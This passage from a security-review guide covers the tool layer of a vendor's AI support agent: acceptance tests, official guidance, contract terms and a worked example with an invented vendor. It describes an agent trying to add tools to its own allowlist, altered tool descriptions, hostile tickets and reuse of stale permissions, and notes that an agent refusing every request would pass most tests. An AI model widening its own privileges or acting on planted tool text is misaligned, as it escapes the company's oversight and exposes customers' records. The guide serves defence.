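The reviewer should run acceptance tests in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system with invented customers and an email service that doesn't deliver messages. Before testing, the reviewer should compare the staging configuration with the vendor's planned production configuration, because a pass in staging means little if the production gateway has different rules.

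| Test | What the reviewer does | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| A tool definition changes after approval | Adds a harmless sentence to the description of an approved test tool | The new text doesn't reach the model until an authorised person approves it, and the tool's owner gets an alert |
| The agent requests a change to its own settings | Asks the agent to add a tool to its allowlist, then sends the same request with the agent's credentials | A component outside the model refuses, the list stays the same, and the log records the attempt |
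| Someone connects a new tool | Connects an unapproved server from an ordinary account, then adds a tool to an approved server | Neither tool's definition reaches the model, and calls to both fail |
| The company revokes access mid-task | Revokes the agent's credentials after its first lookup | The target systems reject all further calls within a time agreed beforehand, such as 60 seconds |
| An investigator reconstructs one action | Gives a colleague the reference number of one email and access to the logs | The colleague identifies who or what started the run, the ticket, the exact arguments, the tool and allowlist versions, any approval, and the result |

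The first test should add harmless text to the tool's description, such as a note that the tool has a new maintainer. A scanner should not flag this, so the test distinguishes a product that pins definitions from one that only looks for suspicious text. The reviewer should repeat the test by changing an argument's description, and then a label such as "read-only", because some pins cover only part of a definition.

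In the second test, the model may decline the request. That is a good sign, but it doesn't test the enforcement point, and a more cleverly worded request might get a different answer, so the reviewer also sends the request directly, bypassing the model. If the agent has no tool that could change its settings, the reviewer should still check whether the agent's credentials would allow such a change.

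The third test has two parts because a product that blocks every unknown server may still accept a new tool from a known server. The NSA warns that this can often happen without new approval.

For the fourth test, the reviewer has to revoke access while the agent is working, because a test between runs would miss an agent that keeps relying on permissions it checked at startup. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's example scenarios, an agent that handles support tickets checks permissions when it starts and then reuses the saved results. An attacker who compromises one of its components can use those results to reach account functions that should need a new check each time.

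The reviewer should also record when each system accepts its last call. If the company revokes access at 14:00:00 and the database accepts a lookup at 14:00:40, the exposure lasted at least 40 seconds. At one lookup a second, an attacker with a credential for the whole database could read about 40 records in that time.

The colleague in the fifth test should get no help from the vendor's engineers, who may know things that the logs don't contain. It's worth repeating the test with a call that the gateway refused, since an investigator must be able to tell a blocked attempt from a completed one. The reviewer should also try to alter a log entry using the agent's account, because the agencies advise giving agents no write access to logs.

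An agent that refused every request would pass most of these tests. The reviewer therefore also needs to run ordinary work, perhaps 100 typical tickets, and agree beforehand how many the agent should complete. OpenAI recommends a new review whenever an agent gains tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to a different execution environment, and those are good times to repeat the tests.

### What official guidance asks for, and how binding it is

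NSA (2026) announced the six agencies' guidance on 30 April and CISA (2026) followed on 1 May. Several of its recommendations bear directly on the three threats:

- Restrict agents to an approved list of tools and versions, and check regularly that these are still secure.
- Prohibit agents from changing their own privileges.
- Keep tool descriptions in a consistent format without persuasive language.
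- Record each use of a tool in a form that people can read.
- Consult CISA's guidance on software bills of materials, which list a product's components, when procuring an agent.

Read literally, the agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks rules out the support agent, because it handles customers' records. The advice would also rule out many of the agents that businesses want to buy. A company can reasonably decide to accept more risk than the agencies advise, but it should do so knowingly and record who made the decision.

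This guidance is not law. The Australian Signals Directorate describes it as general, tells readers not to treat it as legal advice, and accepts no liability for losses from relying on it.

The NSA's information sheet on MCP (NSA, 2026), released on 20 May, is more technical. It recommends that organisations keep an inventory of every MCP agent and tool they run, with versions, patch history and known security problems. It also recommends choosing MCP projects that are still maintained, because many popular servers no longer are. Companies that audit code are advised to use their strictest process for MCP servers.

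The sheet comes without warranties. The NSA produced it as part of its work for US national security systems, the Department of War and defence contractors, but its recommendations are for anyone adopting MCP. It cites the November 2025 version of the protocol. A vendor could therefore follow the sheet without considering the changes of July 2026, so the reviewer should ask which version the product uses.

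Vendors may also claim to follow work by NIST, the US standards agency, or OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OpenAI cites OWASP's list and NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative when describing how security frameworks are changing to cover agents. The six agencies recommend OWASP's work and MITRE ATLAS for threat modelling but describe the relevant standards as immature. A claim of "alignment" with a developing framework gives the reviewer little information about a particular product. The reviewer can ask the vendor to name the control that addresses each item in the framework and to show a test of that control.

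### Contract terms

A contract can make the advice binding on one vendor. It also covers the period after the review, when the vendor can change the product. Five terms matter most for the tool layer:

- **Notice of tool changes.** The vendor tells the company before it adds a tool, changes a definition, widens a permission or moves a tool to another operator. For urgent security fixes, it can give notice at the same time.
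- **Component inventory.** The vendor supplies a current list of tools, servers, software packages and models, with versions and suppliers. The list has to include remote services, which an ordinary software inventory may leave out because the vendor calls them without shipping them.
- **Log access.** The company can export its own logs in a usable format for an agreed period, including after the contract ends. The logs contain everything the fifth acceptance test needs.
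- **Incident notice.** The vendor reports incidents within a fixed time, such as 24 hours after discovering them. OpenAI's definition of an incident would work well here, because it includes failures that could plausibly have caused an unauthorised effect.
- **Right to test.** The company can repeat the acceptance tests after a significant change and hire an outside tester. On a shared platform, the vendor can reasonably confine testing to the company's own account or a staging copy.

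Each contract term should state what happens if the vendor breaks it. For example, if the vendor adds a tool without notice, the company might have the right to suspend the agent without paying for the time it is off.

Notice is the easiest of these terms to overvalue because it relies on the vendor knowing about the change. A vendor whose account has been taken over won't announce what the intruder does. Pinning has to stop the changed tool with or without notice, which mainly helps the tool's owner decide whether to approve the new version.

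OpenAI also suggests asking suppliers for their threat models and past security audits during onboarding. These documents are most useful before the contract is signed, while the buyer can still make fixing any unresolved findings a condition of the sale.

### Reviewing a vendor of the support agent

Fennimore is an invented vendor that offers to run the support agent on its own platform. The buyer will keep its customer database and run the connector to it. Fennimore answers the whole questionnaire confidently, and the reviewer checks those answers by asking for exported configuration and running the five tests.

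| Fennimore's answer | What the reviewer finds | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent has five tools." | A wildcard approves every tool on the database server, including export_customers | List each permitted tool by name and leave out export_customers |
| "We pin every tool." | The gateway withholds a changed main description, but a changed argument description reaches the model | Pin the whole definition |
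| "The agent can't edit its own settings." | The gateway refuses the direct request and the list doesn't change | None |
| "Unapproved tools can't run." | The gateway blocks a new server, but a new tool on the database server works immediately | Same fix as for the wildcard, then a repeat of the test |
| "We can revoke access instantly." | The run stops after 4 seconds, but the database accepts the old credential for another 26 minutes | Issue short-lived credentials for one customer, and have the database reject revoked ones |
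| "We log everything." | The investigator finds the ticket, the arguments and the result, but not which tool definition the model read | Record the hashes of the definition and the allowlist |
| "An independent firm has tested us." | The report is 14 months old and covers only the customer website | Commission a test of the agent within six months |

The agent also completes 91 of 100 ordinary tickets, above the 85 that the two sides had agreed.

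Fennimore's answers were partly true. It pins tools, though incompletely, and can stop a run almost instantly. The wildcard is the most serious finding because it causes two of the failures and exposes the whole customer database.

The company has to fix part of the revocation problem itself. Fennimore has to request narrower credentials, but only the company can make its database reject revoked ones. If the review sent every condition to the vendor, the database would still accept revoked credentials.

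The reviewer recommends approving the agent conditionally, in two stages, similar to the gradual deployment that the Australian Signals Directorate recommends. In the first stage, the agent gets only read_ticket, search_manual and draft_reply. Employees look up customers and send the replies. The agent has no tool for reading customer records or sending data out, so it has none of the combinations counted earlier. A hostile ticket could still produce a misleading draft, and tickets often contain personal details, so the company has to limit access to the drafts, and an employee has to read each one before sending it.

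The agent gets lookup_customer and send_email in the second stage, once Fennimore and the company have met the conditions and the tests that failed now pass. The gateway will restrict each email to the verified customer's address. Because this stage goes beyond the agencies' advice on sensitive tasks, the head of customer support has to accept the remaining risk in writing. The approval lasts six months but ends sooner if Fennimore adds a tool or changes the model without a new review. If the conditions are still unmet after 90 days, the agent stays in the first stage and the company can cancel.

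Fennimore accepts these conditions but objects to two contract terms, which require it to give advance notice of every change in wording and to export logs. The company can compromise on notice, because the repaired pin will hold back changed definitions whether or not a notice arrives. But it should insist on the logs, because without them it couldn't find out which customers an incident had affected. If Fennimore won't export them, the agent shouldn't get access to customer records.
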